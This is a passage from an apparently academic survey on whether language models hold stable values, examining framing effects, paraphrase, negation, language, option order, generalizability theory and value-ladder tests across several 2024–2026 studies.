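The principle is harder to apply when the facts differ as well as the words. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group whether they would pay $10 for a theatre ticket after discovering they had lost a $10 bill, and 88% said yes. They asked another group whether they would buy a second $10 ticket after losing the first, and only 46% said yes. In both cases the theatregoer has lost something worth $10 and can see the play for another $10. To an economist the difference is irrelevant, but many respondents apparently felt that $20 was too much for a play. Whether the change belongs in N or in R depends on whether that feeling is a reason.

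### Frames that carry information

Two logically equivalent descriptions can still give a listener different information. People rate beef described as "75% lean" more highly than beef described as "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how this apparently irrational preference could be rational. On their explanation, "75% lean" implies that beef is usually less lean than that, and "25% fat" implies that it is usually less fatty. A listener who draws those inferences has a reason to prefer the beef described as lean.

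In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue that a framing effect is irrational only if the descriptions are information equivalent, meaning that the speaker's choice of words supports no inference relevant to the decision. For instance, speakers are more likely to mention the success rate of a research team that impresses them and the failure rate of one that doesn't, so listeners can infer something about the team from which rate is mentioned. They note that logical equivalence is usually obvious, but that information equivalence depends on how people talk. They consider it an open question whether their analysis extends to choices between risks, such as the disease problem.

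Language models learn from what people write, so they could well pick up these conventions. A tester who swaps "succeeds 60% of the time" for "fails 40% of the time" may therefore be giving the model a small reason to answer differently. The tester could guard against this by telling the model that a coin toss decided the wording, which would make any remaining shift in its answers harder to justify.

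The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that some framing effects are rational because a frame can itself supply a reason. Suppose a woman could describe the same act as reporting a theft or as betraying her brother. She may know both descriptions are true and still find that each brings out something that matters. His critics reply that the problem remains, because she now needs a rational way to choose between the frames.

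The reply seems right for an ideal respondent. Someone who had already considered both the theft and the brother would have no reason to change her mind when a questioner mentioned one of them. But people rarely consider everything in advance, and neither do models that answer with a single letter. A description that draws attention to a neglected consideration can improve a decision without adding any facts, so it is difficult to treat every framing effect as a sign that the respondent has no real values.

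### People fail the test and still have values

The students in the disease experiment violated invariance by 50 percentage points, and nobody concluded that they didn't care about saving lives. If having values required perfect stability, hardly any human would have them. The two-part test therefore makes more sense as an ideal that respondents approach to different degrees.

A choice that changes with the wording may also count against only one of the values involved. The disease problem shows that the students had no settled attitude to risk when lives were at stake. It gives no reason to doubt that they wanted fewer deaths, since either programme is consistent with that preference in both versions. Similarly, a model that switches between two defensible options when the wording changes may have no settled view on how to trade them off, but still firmly value what both are meant to protect.

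People also tend to correct themselves when they notice an inconsistency. In another problem, 73% of the students chose one pair of gambles, while only 3% chose a pair that offered the same chances of slightly better results. When Tversky and Kahneman combined each pair into a single gamble for a new group of 86, all of them chose the better one. They suggest that people who discover that a preference depends on the frame will normally reconsider it, even if it isn't clear which answer to give up. They add that such reversals are not necessarily irrational, because exploring every alternative description takes effort.

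This defence of human respondents has limits. Limited attention can excuse people, but it is a weaker excuse for a model that has time to reason at length. Accepting some instability also doesn't mean accepting unlimited instability. Libert and colleagues found that paraphrases could change the rate at which a model took an action by as much as 99 percentage points, about twice the shift in the disease problem.

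### A thousand cases with irrelevant additions

The most direct large test of stability in moral judgment is MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short dilemmas. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 write the dilemmas to cover five kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in four social settings. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each case, first on its own and then with one of three kinds of irrelevant addition:

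- A short story before the dilemma, which could be unpleasant, neutral or pleasant, such as a picnic in the park.
- Extra details inside the dilemma, such as a clock ticking.
- An unrelated earlier conversation between a user and a chatbot.

The researchers checked only whether the lists changed, not whether they were good. They relied on earlier comparisons with people for evidence that models do well on clean cases. Checking only for changes avoided the cost of human raters and the use of another model as the judge, which would have needed the same sensitivity they were testing.

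To compare two lists, they used an embedding, which turns text into a long series of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They matched each feature in one list with the most similar feature in the other and averaged the similarities. The highest possible score is 1. They also compared each model's lists for 500 pairs of unrelated dilemmas, which gave a floor of 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model.

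In 34 of the 40 combinations of model and condition, the additions significantly changed the number of features listed. But the average similarity for each model was between 0.80 and 0.86, far above its floor. Kilov and colleagues conclude that irrelevant material affects how finely a model divides up the moral features of a case more than which features it identifies. This conclusion is more optimistic than those of earlier work, including some of their own.

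They warn that a model giving the same generic list for every dilemma would look perfectly stable. Their floor partly guards against this, because such a model's lists for unrelated dilemmas would also be identical, raising its floor to 1. A model can score well above its floor only if its lists differ between cases and stay similar within a case. This is a crude version of the two-part test, though it compares different dilemmas rather than one dilemma with and without an added reason.

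### What a similarity score can miss

A floor shows what complete failure would look like, but the results also need a ceiling, which would be the similarity between two sets of lists that a model produced for the same clean dilemma. This would probably be below 1 because the wording varies from run to run. A score of 0.85 under distraction would mean that the additions had almost no effect if the ceiling were 0.86, but that they had changed something if it were 0.95. Kilov and colleagues don't report this comparison, which would take little compute.

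Averaging also hides the loss of a single feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of a clean dilemma, and nine of them have a match in the distracted list with a similarity of 0.87. The tenth is missing, and its closest substitute has a similarity of 0.60. The average is then (9 × 0.87 + 0.60) / 10, or 0.843, only 0.027 lower than if nothing were missing. Claude Opus 4.6's scores varied by about that much from one dilemma to the next, so a model could overlook that a patient never consented and still get a normal score.

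Sentences that make opposite claims about the same subject can also have similar embeddings. "Anika has a duty to keep up the tradition" and "Anika has no duty to keep up the tradition" share nearly all their words. To test whether their measure could detect failures, Kilov and colleagues applied it to a very small model with half a billion parameters, and several of the model's scores fell to the floor or below. This shows that the measure detects gross failures, but they acknowledge that it may be too coarse to detect subtler moral shifts.

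Even identical lists wouldn't guarantee identical values, because the lists show which considerations enter a model's weighted sum but not how much weight each one gets. Two models could both mention family loyalty and unpaid work and still give opposite advice.

### Adding consequences, emotion and kinship

Responsiveness needs the opposite experiment, in which researchers add something that might matter and see whether the verdict moves. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, ran one with 22 models and 302 dilemmas. In each dilemma, one of the two actions breaks a moral rule, such as "Do not kill". For example, a criminal gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers made up to three changes to each dilemma:

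- Consequences: killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang.
- Emotion: a recording carries the hostages' terrified screams and pleas for help.
- Kinship: the hostages are "your family".

They asked each question 60 times, in three forms and with both orders of the options, and subtracted the original probability of breaking the rule from the new one. Most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points, nearly always towards breaking the rule. Models that rarely broke rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

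The researchers also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, showing each person only one version of each. These are the average shifts, in percentage points:

| | Consequences | Emotion | Kinship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 open models | 11.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 7 proprietary models | 9.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| People | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |

The models responded most to consequences, while the people responded most to kinship. Part of the difference may come from the survey's instructions, which told people to go with their gut feeling. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that emotion and kinship work more through intuition, and consequences more through deliberation.

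The models that agreed most with people about the original dilemmas were not always the ones that shifted most like people. GPT-4o Mini agreed with people most often, 65% of the time. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed with them only 35% of the time, but it tended to shift most in the same dilemmas as people did. Its correlations with people's shifts were 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for emotion, compared with 0.40 and 0.50 for GPT-4o Mini.

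This finding is plausible but rather weakly supported. Each dilemma had four versions, and only about 33 people saw each version. The standard error of a difference between two such groups is about 12 percentage points, as large as the average human shift. The measured human shifts for individual dilemmas are therefore very noisy, and even a model that responded exactly as people do would have correlated fairly weakly with them.

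Sauter and Schirmer also acknowledge that their study has no control for irrelevant additions. Some of the shift might occur whenever the dilemma gets longer, or whenever the added words draw attention to the hostages. A better experiment would also add an irrelevant clause of the same length, such as one about the colour of the gang's van, and subtract its effect. MORPH-1K has the opposite gap, with many irrelevant additions and no relevant ones. Nobody can combine the two sets of results to judge any one model, because the studies used different dilemmas and measured different things. Testing the direction of change properly also requires reasons of graded strength, not just one addition per dilemma.

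### Who decides what counts as a reason

This assumes that the researcher can sort changes into N and R, and moral theories differ on how to do so. Kinship is the clearest case. Most people think they owe more to their own family than to strangers, so learning that the hostages are relatives gives them a reason to act. A strict utilitarian, who counts everyone's interests equally, would say it gives no extra reason, since strangers have families too. If a model's answer doesn't change when the hostages are relatives, the utilitarian sees proper stability and most other people see a failure to respond to a reason.

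The emotional version has a similar problem. Anyone could have guessed that hostages are terrified, so the screams arguably add no information and belong in N. But someone who thinks vivid details help us grasp how bad suffering is might put them in R. If they belong in N, the survey respondents failed the test by 10.5 points.

People can disagree about whether a detail is irrelevant. In one MORPH-1K dilemma, Anika wants to replace a family ritual for sharing out the care of elderly relatives with a paid agency. One of the details treated as irrelevant is that she works as a nurse. Two experts checked a sample of 30 dilemmas and agreed almost completely that the added details didn't matter. But a nurse presumably knows more than most people about what paid carers can do, which might be a reason to take her proposal more seriously.

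The kinship result is even harder to interpret because a language model has no family. When a dilemma refers to "your family", the model has to either answer as a person with a family would or treat the phrase as fiction. Its smaller shift could mean that it is more impartial than people, or only that it doesn't treat the relationship as its own.

Technical methods also cannot settle how responsive a model should be. Sauter and Schirmer could increase or reduce the shifts in a small Llama model by adjusting its internal activity while it answered. They suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity to context and a personal assistant more. A developer who can make such adjustments still has to decide which considerations the model should respond to.

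Researchers can avoid some of the dispute by using cases on which nearly everyone agrees. In the settled cases in Libert and colleagues' experiment, for example, every party wants the same option and the relevant authority permits it. But such cases reveal little about how a model handles the conflicts on which people's values differ.

A researcher could also test a model against its own account of what matters, by asking it whether family ties should affect the hostage decision and then checking whether they do. A model that called kinship irrelevant and still became 12 points more willing to kill for "your family" would be inconsistent whichever moral theory is correct. In this test, the model's answers determine N and R, rather than the researcher's judgment. The test works only if the model gives the same account each time someone asks.

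## Whether a value must survive changes of wording, order, format and language

A shift in a model's answers is evidence against attributing a value to it only to the extent that the question stayed the same. This is easiest to establish when only the order or labels of the options change, because no moral theory treats an option's position or letter as a reason to choose it, though theories disagree about considerations such as kinship. Negation and paraphrase sometimes change the question, and translation can change what the model infers about the person asking.

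### Order, labels and the direction of the scale

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Each question had a four-point scale. They reversed the direction of the scale, so that "very important" came last instead of first, and varied whether the model replied with a number or with the text of the option. Every model changed a significant share of its answers.

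To judge the size of these shifts, they converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the shifts with the standard deviation of the differences between human answers in 15 countries, which was 0.114. The shifts were often larger. Reversing the scale could therefore move a model past several countries, which is a serious problem for anyone claiming that it answers like a Brazilian. The comparison is less informative about whether the model has a value at all. National averages lie close together because they smooth out disagreements between individuals, and the figure doesn't measure how far people's own answers move when a survey reverses its scale.

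The same researchers also tested a less direct method. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs of letters for each of six cultural dimensions. The models then evaluated the letters under four kinds of change:

| Change | Dimensions affected (p < 0.01) | Smallest and largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each alone | 3 of 6 | 0.025 to 0.168 |
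| Scale of 4, 5 or 6 points | 4 of 6 | 0.031 to 0.088 |
| Role of hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 3 of 6 | 0.064 to 0.367 |
| Giving reasons before the rating or not | 3 of 6 | 0.015 to 0.770 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the effects in the second and third are standard deviations and the others are differences. Changing the length of the scale, the purest change of format in the table, had small effects. Changing the role had larger effects, and Khan and colleagues consider this change trivial too. But a career coach is on the applicant's side, while a hiring manager may have to work with the applicant, so the two could reasonably prefer different letters.

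Small models can change their answers when a prompt is reworded or reformatted without changing its meaning. Schwager and colleagues tested 13 small models, and in most of them, rewriting the task instruction or replacing the labels 1–5 with letters or Roman numerals changed the answers more than paraphrasing the question did. On the Big Five questionnaire, answers to two equivalent prompts differed on average by between half a point and one point on a five-point scale. The researchers read the answers from the probabilities of the first token with reasoning switched off, which may exaggerate the effect of format. They also warn that stable answers can be a bad sign, since one of the smallest models barely reacted to some parts of the prompt because it had failed to process them.

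*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) classifies such shifts as failures of parallel-forms reliability, meaning that two versions of a test that should be interchangeable are not. A preference for one position may also contribute to the stable ranking of models in *GYROval*, which printed each item's two options in a fixed order. The option that raises the score came second in 129 of the 141 items whose scoring direction the researchers could identify. A pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but its details are lost.

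The four views nearly agree about order and labels. Those who look for a coherent ranking average over both orders. Those who see values as products of the instrument count a shift in answers as evidence for their position, and those who think values should change only for reasons count it as a clear failure. Someone who attributes values to a model in a context could say that the model has one value when honesty is option A and another when it is option B, but defining contexts that narrowly would make the idea useless.

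### Allowing the answer "no preference"

Mazeika and colleagues inferred from forced choices that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than lives in others. Khan and colleagues suspected that this result depended on the lack of a neutral option. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of the eleven countries from that analysis, in both orders and in three trials, at the same temperature as the original study. One version of the question had a four-point scale, on which every answer favours one country. The other had five points, with "No preference" in the middle.

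GPT-4o again placed some countries above others on the four-point scale, but on the five-point scale it chose "No preference" in 100% of comparisons, so every country scored exactly 0.50.

If adding a neutral option only changes the format, this is a large failure of invariance. The lives at stake are the same in both versions, and a respondent with a strong preference has no reason to abandon it just because a middle option was added. Khan and colleagues take roughly this position, describing the outputs as "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms".

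But the two scales arguably measure different things. The four-point version measures which way the respondent leans if it has to lean, and the five-point version also measures whether it leans at all. A doctor with one dose and two patients has to choose between them, and her choice doesn't contradict a belief that their lives matter equally.

This second reading is more plausible, but it still doesn't show that GPT-4o values some lives more than others. The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* measures the gap in utility between two outcomes relative to the noise in the choices. A respondent that considered all lives equal but broke ties alphabetically would pick Brazil over China in 20 trials out of 20, and the fitted utilities would be far apart. When the numbers of lives are equal, a consistent tie-breaker produces the same choices as a strong preference.

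Unequal numbers can distinguish a real preference from a tie-breaker, because a tie-breaker should stop affecting the choice as soon as one option saves more people. The exchange rates came from curves fitted to several quantities, and a true rate of ten to one would mean that the model still favoured one country when the other option saved many more people. That is some evidence for a real preference. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of estimating exchange rates, so their experiment doesn't refute it. A better test would offer GPT-4o a choice between saving one life in a favoured country and five in another, with "No preference" available. If it chose the five, that would suggest that the forced choice had created the inequality. Choosing the one would confirm the inequality, and even "No preference" would be hard to reconcile with valuing lives equally.

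Removing the neutral option can create a preference, but including it can hide a preference that the model has. Developers train models to be even-handed about nationality, so "No preference" is the safest answer, whatever the model would do if it had to allocate something.

### Negation

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, tested whether 23 models give consistent verdicts when a proposal contains the word "not". They wrote 14 dilemmas and expressed the decision in each of them in four ways. For a robbery to pay for medical care, the four statements are roughly these:

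- They should rob the store.
- They should not rob the store.
- They should get the care even if it means robbing the store.
- They should not get the care if it means robbing the store.

The researchers asked each model 30 times whether it agreed with each statement, and got 39,975 usable answers. They counted agreement with the first and third statements, and disagreement with the second and fourth, as endorsing the robbery. Their index is the highest of the four endorsement rates minus the lowest, so a model that always endorses the robbery and one that always rejects it both score 0.

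The average was 0.52. It was 0.81 for the small open models and 0.36 for both the American and the Chinese commercial models. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.00, while OLMo 3, a small open model, scored the maximum of 1.00. Subtracting the endorsement rates from 100% where necessary gives the share of answers that disagreed with each statement:

| Statement | Small open models | US commercial models |
|---|---|---|
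| Should do it | 71% | 75% |
| Should not do it | 80% | 40% |
| Goal, even if it means doing it | 54% | 66% |
| Not the goal, if it means doing it | 97% | 61% |

The small models mostly disagreed with statements that people should do these things and also with statements that they should not. Elkins and Chun suggest that the models overlook the "not" and react to the robbery in both sentences. A general tendency to disagree would produce much the same figures, and Huang found such a tendency in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model.

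A third explanation is that a model can consistently reject both "they should" and "they should not", because an act can be permissible without being required. Someone who thinks that a worker may take a better-paid job against her principles, but doesn't have to, will disagree with both statements. The index gives this person the worst possible score, even though their view is consistent. Some of the results fit this explanation. A dilemma about values and income was among those with the highest scores, while one about patient confidentiality, where most people see a clear duty, scored near zero. The explanation is less plausible for robbery, since small models are unlikely to have subtle views about whether it is optional. Asking separately whether an act is permissible and whether it is required would show how much of the fragility is real. Elkins and Chun acknowledge a related problem,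 that "should not" implies that someone was considering the act.

### Paraphrase and framing

Early results on paraphrase were fairly encouraging. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) found that large models of the time were about as consistent as people when a question was reworded, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia.

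Later work has questioned what counts as a paraphrase. Moore and colleagues had checked 657 English paraphrases on controversial topics and removed only three for changing the meaning. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) applied a stricter rule to part of the same dataset and excluded 19 of 108 pairs. For example, "necessary" is stronger than "should", and "everyone" covers more people than "citizens", so someone who favours free health care for citizens but not for tourists would be right to answer the two versions differently. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues more generally that paraphrases are usually similar in meaning but not identical.

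Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, changed the presentation more deliberately. They collected 24,070 decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles, and had a language model rewrite them in three ways while keeping the facts:

- Value-tinted versions described the situation in terms that suit one value. A post with "harmful ideology" became either "unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate".
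- Temporal versions described one option by its immediate consequences and the other by its long-term ones.
- Vivid versions made an option more concrete, so that "censor the post" became hitting a button that stops it from spreading.

The frames favoured the option that the model had originally rejected. The researchers report that they reversed 28.6% of decisions on average, but this needs to be compared with the effect of ordinary paraphrase. Averaging their figures for three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gives the following:

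| Frame | Decisions reversed by the frame | Decisions reversed by a plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted | 41% | 20% |
| Temporal | 30% | 20% |
| Vivid | 13% | 15% |

The vivid versions, which add the least information, had no more effect than a paraphrase, while the value-tinted versions had twice the effect. Hwang and colleagues treat all three kinds of rewording as irrelevant to the decision, and an automated check found that they preserved the facts. But calling a post unsafe suggests that it could hurt someone, so the value-tinted versions are not information equivalent in Sher and McKenzie's sense.

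If values should follow reasons, the figures in the right-hand column are more worrying. Small models changed about one decision in six when only the wording changed. Some of these reversals may be random, since a model that gives two options about equal probability will sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. A defender of coherent rankings could also treat the reversals as near-ties, which would be reasonable if they occurred mainly in close cases.

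### Longer answers, and reasoning first

Most tests require a model to answer with a single letter, but people usually ask chatbots for paragraphs. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared short and long answers from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in five families. For short answers, they used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should disclose her health status, and inferred from the choices how strongly a model preferred each of 301 values. For long answers, they asked the models for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, with the most important first, and measured a value's importance by its average position in the list.

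The two sets of preferences correlated only weakly. Training the models to follow instructions and suit users' preferences strengthened the correlation a little. Results from the lists of 10 and 20 arguments matched each other more closely than either matched results from the lists of 5.

Length may not be blamed for all of this. Nair and Wang scored the short answers by which side they chose and the long ones by which argument came first, and people don't always start with the argument that decides the matter. Someone might begin with privacy out of politeness and still conclude that Emma should tell. One of the models, OLMo, also gave inconsistent orderings when it answered the same dilemma repeatedly at the same length, so its long and short answers could not have agreed closely. Asking for a verdict at the end of the long answer would make the comparison fairer.

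Reasoning before answering raises a harder problem, because it may legitimately change the answer even though the question stays the same. In people, a judgment made after reflection is often more truly the person's own than a first reaction is. But reasoning could also distort the answer, if the model generated a plausible argument for its initial response and that text then influenced its final answer.

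The evidence on how reasoning affects models' choices is mixed. Requiring reasons produced the largest single effect in Khan and colleagues' cover-letter experiments. In *GYROval*, by contrast, five models made the same choice with and without reasoning 90–97% of the time. Elkins and Chun found that reasoning reduced the fragility of Grok 4.1 from 0.48 to 0.23, but other model families improved less, and some combinations of model and dilemma got worse.

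We can judge whether reasoning expresses a value or distorts it by checking whether it makes a model's answers to different versions of a question more alike. The size of the change can't show this. Suppose a model endorses an act 30% of the time under one wording and 70% under another. If reasoning moves the figures to 60% and 62%, the model has probably found a view that doesn't depend on the wording. If it moves them to 50% and 90%, the gap between the wordings is as large as before, and reasoning has only added another influence. By this criterion, Grok's reasoned answers are better evidence of its values than its immediate ones.

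### Language

A model may answer a question differently in Spanish than in another language because the translation is faulty, or because the model is adapting its answer to the different circumstances in which Spanish speakers tend to live. The model seems to weigh the same considerations differently in the two languages only if neither explanation accounts for the difference.

A second translation can be used to check results from the first. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the 62-item Political Compass questionnaire to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large, in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten pairs of models ranked in the opposite order from English, depending on the language and on whether the axis was economic or social, though some of the models involved had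 nearly equal scores.

The researchers then tried new independent translations of the questionnaire, paraphrases in all three languages and a second political test. The differences between languages remained, so the official translations can't be the whole explanation. But the size and sometimes the direction of particular shifts changed with the version. A claim that a certain model is further left in French therefore needs much more evidence than a claim that its score depends on language.

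Other studies find that language has little effect. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe one by Weeber and colleagues, who used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in five Western European languages and found hardly any significant differences. Weeber and colleagues had first screened fifteen models and kept only the six that passed robustness tests, which may be the most important difference between the studies. If a model's answers shift with any change to the prompt, they will also shift with a change of language, so screening out such models removes much of the apparent effect of language.

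*GYROval* compared eleven models on the same scenarios in English and Russian. The average shift was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models stayed in much the same order, with rank correlations of 0.90 on one axis and 0.79 on the other. If each of the roughly 3,200 answers per model and axis is treated as separate evidence, 11 of the 22 shifts are significant after correction for multiple tests. But those answers are mostly repetitions of 112 scenarios, and none of the shifts is significant when the scenario is the unit of analysis. The scenario-level analysis is the right one for a claim about values in general. Some of the shift may be due to translation, since a few Russian items have about half as many words as the English originals, or fewer.

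*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports even closer agreement. Ten models answered a value questionnaire in English and Chinese, and each model's two profiles correlated at 0.954 or higher. Correlations do not measure shifts in level, however, so this result is compatible with the shifts found in the other studies.

Separating cultural knowledge from value requires a different experiment. Raising fuel taxes has different effects in a country with good trains than in one without them, and a model may infer the country from the language of the question. The tester could name the country in every version, so that the English and Spanish questions both concern Argentina. If the difference between the answers disappears, the model was responding to circumstances, as it should on the view based on reasons. If the difference remains, that gives some support to the view that values belong to a model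 in a context.

The tester also has to check the scoring. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) points out that software that grades free text may score similar content differently in different languages. The difference in scores would then come from the grading software rather than the model.

### How much of a score is due to the asking

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains how to apply it to the scores language models give to people's writing. A test of values instead measures the model itself, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) does with benchmarks.

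Suppose that three models choose between an honest reply and a polite one, in three wordings and both orders. These invented figures are the percentages of runs in which each model picks honesty:

| | Wording 1, honesty first | Wording 1, honesty second | Wording 2, honesty first | Wording 2, honesty second | Wording 3, honesty first | Wording 3, honesty second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
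| Model A | 94 | 76 | 78 | 64 | 77 | 61 | 75 |
| Model B | 70 | 44 | 69 | 41 | 68 | 38 | 55 |
| Model C | 43 | 39 | 42 | 36 | 26 | 24 | 35 |

A researcher who gave A the last version and B the first would conclude that B cares more about honesty, by 70 to 61. The theory treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + model + wording + order + (model × wording) + (model × order) + remainder.

The model term is the consistent difference between models, which is the best available estimate of the value. The wording and order terms are shifts that all the models share, and the product terms are shifts specific to one model. For example, B loses 28 points on average when honesty comes second, while C loses only 4.

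Analysis of variance gives the size of each term:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model (the value) | 356 | 61% |
| Wording | 28 | 5% |
| Order | 104 | 18% |
| Model × wording | 23 | 4% |
| Model × order | 71 | 12% |
| Remainder | 2 | less than 1% |

The first figure, 356, is a little lower than the variance of the three averages, 400, because how the question was asked still adds to that variance. The three wordings add 23/3, the two orders add 71/2 and the remainder adds 2/6, and the first figure is what is left after subtracting these.

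If a researcher asks each model once, in a version picked at random, 61% of the variation in scores is due to the value and the rest to how the question was asked. This 61% is the dependability coefficient, which applies to claims about how high a model scores. If all the models get the same version, shifts that affect every model equally cancel out when the models are compared, and the share due to the value rises to 356/(356 + 23 + 71 + 2), or 79%. This is the generalizability coefficient, which applies to claims about which model scores higher.

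Using more versions improves both coefficients. A test can cover both possible orders but not every possible wording. If the value is defined as the average over both orders, the six versions together give coefficients of 0.96 for levels and 0.98 for ranking.

Repeating the same version is far less useful. In the simulated data that Kishore analyses, repeated runs of a single set-up agree at about 0.93, but the generalizability coefficient is only 0.74 once prompts and models count as sources of error. Five runs raise it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88. (There the models are raters, so adding models is a way of averaging out their quirks.)

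Three models are too few to estimate the 61% precisely. In Kishore's example, a variance of 0.077 estimated from three models has a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The model term also includes any bias that every version shares. Kishore added a tendency to reward long answers to the simulated data, and none of the checks on reliability and on agreement with human raters detected it. If the honest reply were always the longer one, a preference for longer replies would count as honesty in the table above.

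### What threshold could be defended

Several researchers have proposed cut-offs. Elkins and Chun, for example, call a model robust if its endorsement rates differ by less than 0.2 between the four statements. But a respondent that endorses an act with a probability of one half, whatever the wording, would still show some difference by chance. With 30 answers per statement, each rate has a standard error of 0.09, and the highest of four such rates exceeds the lowest by about 0.19 on average, so this respondent would often fail the test.

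Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compare the variation in each model's answers to the differences between models. They put ten survey questions to twelve models with 30 versions of the instructions, and also repeated one version ten times. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across versions to the standard deviation across repetitions, then divided the sum by the standard deviation of the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1, the limit they set, for 49 of the 117 usable combinations of model and question.

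If we treat the numerator of the ratio as noise and the denominator as true differences, a ratio of 1 corresponds to a reliability of only 0.5 for a single question, and a reliability of 0.8 would need a ratio of 0.5. The limit of 1 is therefore lenient for anyone who asks only once. The ratio also depends on which other models are in the panel, since adding one with unusual answers would lower every model's ratio without making any of them more stable. The question on homosexuality had a median ratio of 0.57, well below the limit, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not give its most common answer in 25 of 29 versions. Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the reliability of a panel and the robustness of one model are separate matters.

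A threshold that depends on the claim is easier to defend. Before saying that a model favours honesty over politeness, a researcher could require it to choose honesty more than half the time, in both orders, in nearly all of a set of wordings that experts had accepted as equivalent before seeing any results. Model A passes, with scores from 61 to 94. Model B fails because its scores run from 38 to 70, and its average of 55 shouldn't count as a slight preference for honesty. Model C consistently favours politeness. Requiring success in every wording would be too strict, since a critic can always find another wording to test.

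Claims about which model is more honest need a high generalizability coefficient. Psychologists often ask for about 0.8 in research and 0.9 or more for decisions about individuals, and the stricter standard suits an audit of a single model. Claims about exact figures, such as the rate at which a model trades some lives for others, need the most evidence, because changing the format can alter the size of a preference without changing its direction.

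A supporter of the reasons-based view would also require that a good reason move a model more than rewording does. For model A, a good reason would have to shift the score by more than 16 points, the gap between its average scores under the first and third wordings.

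## Whether preferences move in the right direction when reasons are strengthened

A model that answers "yes" to everything will pass any test of whether its answers stay the same, but it will fail a test in which a researcher makes a proposal much worse and expects fewer yeses. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which set out a method for testing language software, calls the first an invariance test and the second a directional expectation test. A researcher can run either without knowing the right answer to any question.

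A model is also unlikely to move in the predicted direction by luck. If it gave unrelated scores to seven versions of an outcome, the scores would fall in the predicted order about once in 5,040 attempts. Responding in the right direction is one of the two parts of the criterion for values that follow reasons. Two studies from 2026 test this part in detail.

### Value ladders

In *Incoherent Values?*, Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Seth Lazar took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and varied how good each one was over seven steps, which they call a value ladder. Step 4 is the original outcome, steps 1 to 3 are worse versions, and steps 5 to 7 are better ones. For "A human is happy for ten minutes", step 1 is a faint flicker of contentment and step 7 is the most intense happiness of the person's life. They excluded outcomes that vary only in quantity, such as sums of money, and those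 with no clearly better direction, such as growth in the number of Hindus.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and human reviewers picked out 35 for revision. GPT-5.5 then judged all 146 in three ways:

- It chose between every two steps of a ladder, in both orders. A ladder passed if the better step won at least 95% of the time, and 123 did.
- It judged ten times whether each move up the ladder changed only the intended property. Nine ladders passed outright and 22 failed. The researchers kept the other 115, which they called inconclusive.
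- It ranked all seven steps at once, and recovered the intended order exactly for 109 ladders.

The experiment used the 100 ladders that survived all three checks, so the check for clean steps was inconclusive for at least 91 of them. A ladder failed that check only if all ten verdicts were "suspect" for at least four of its six moves, so one with three unanimously suspect moves could stay in.

The main experiment set every step against 30 fixed statements, such as the rescue of one alligator. The model chose between the two 20 times, ten in each order, at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes answers most repeatable. For each ladder and statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates, the shares of trials in which the model chose the ladder's outcome. A curve has strict monotonicity if the win rate never falls from one step to the next:

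p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

Ajayi and colleagues give one example of a curve that passes and one that fails, because of the dip at step 5:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

A model's score is the share of its 3,000 curves that pass. The average over 16 configurations was 59.5%, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The slides for *Incoherent Values?* show a real failure. GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between human happiness and the alligator, and the win rate for happiness fell between steps 3 and 4 and again between steps 6 and 7.

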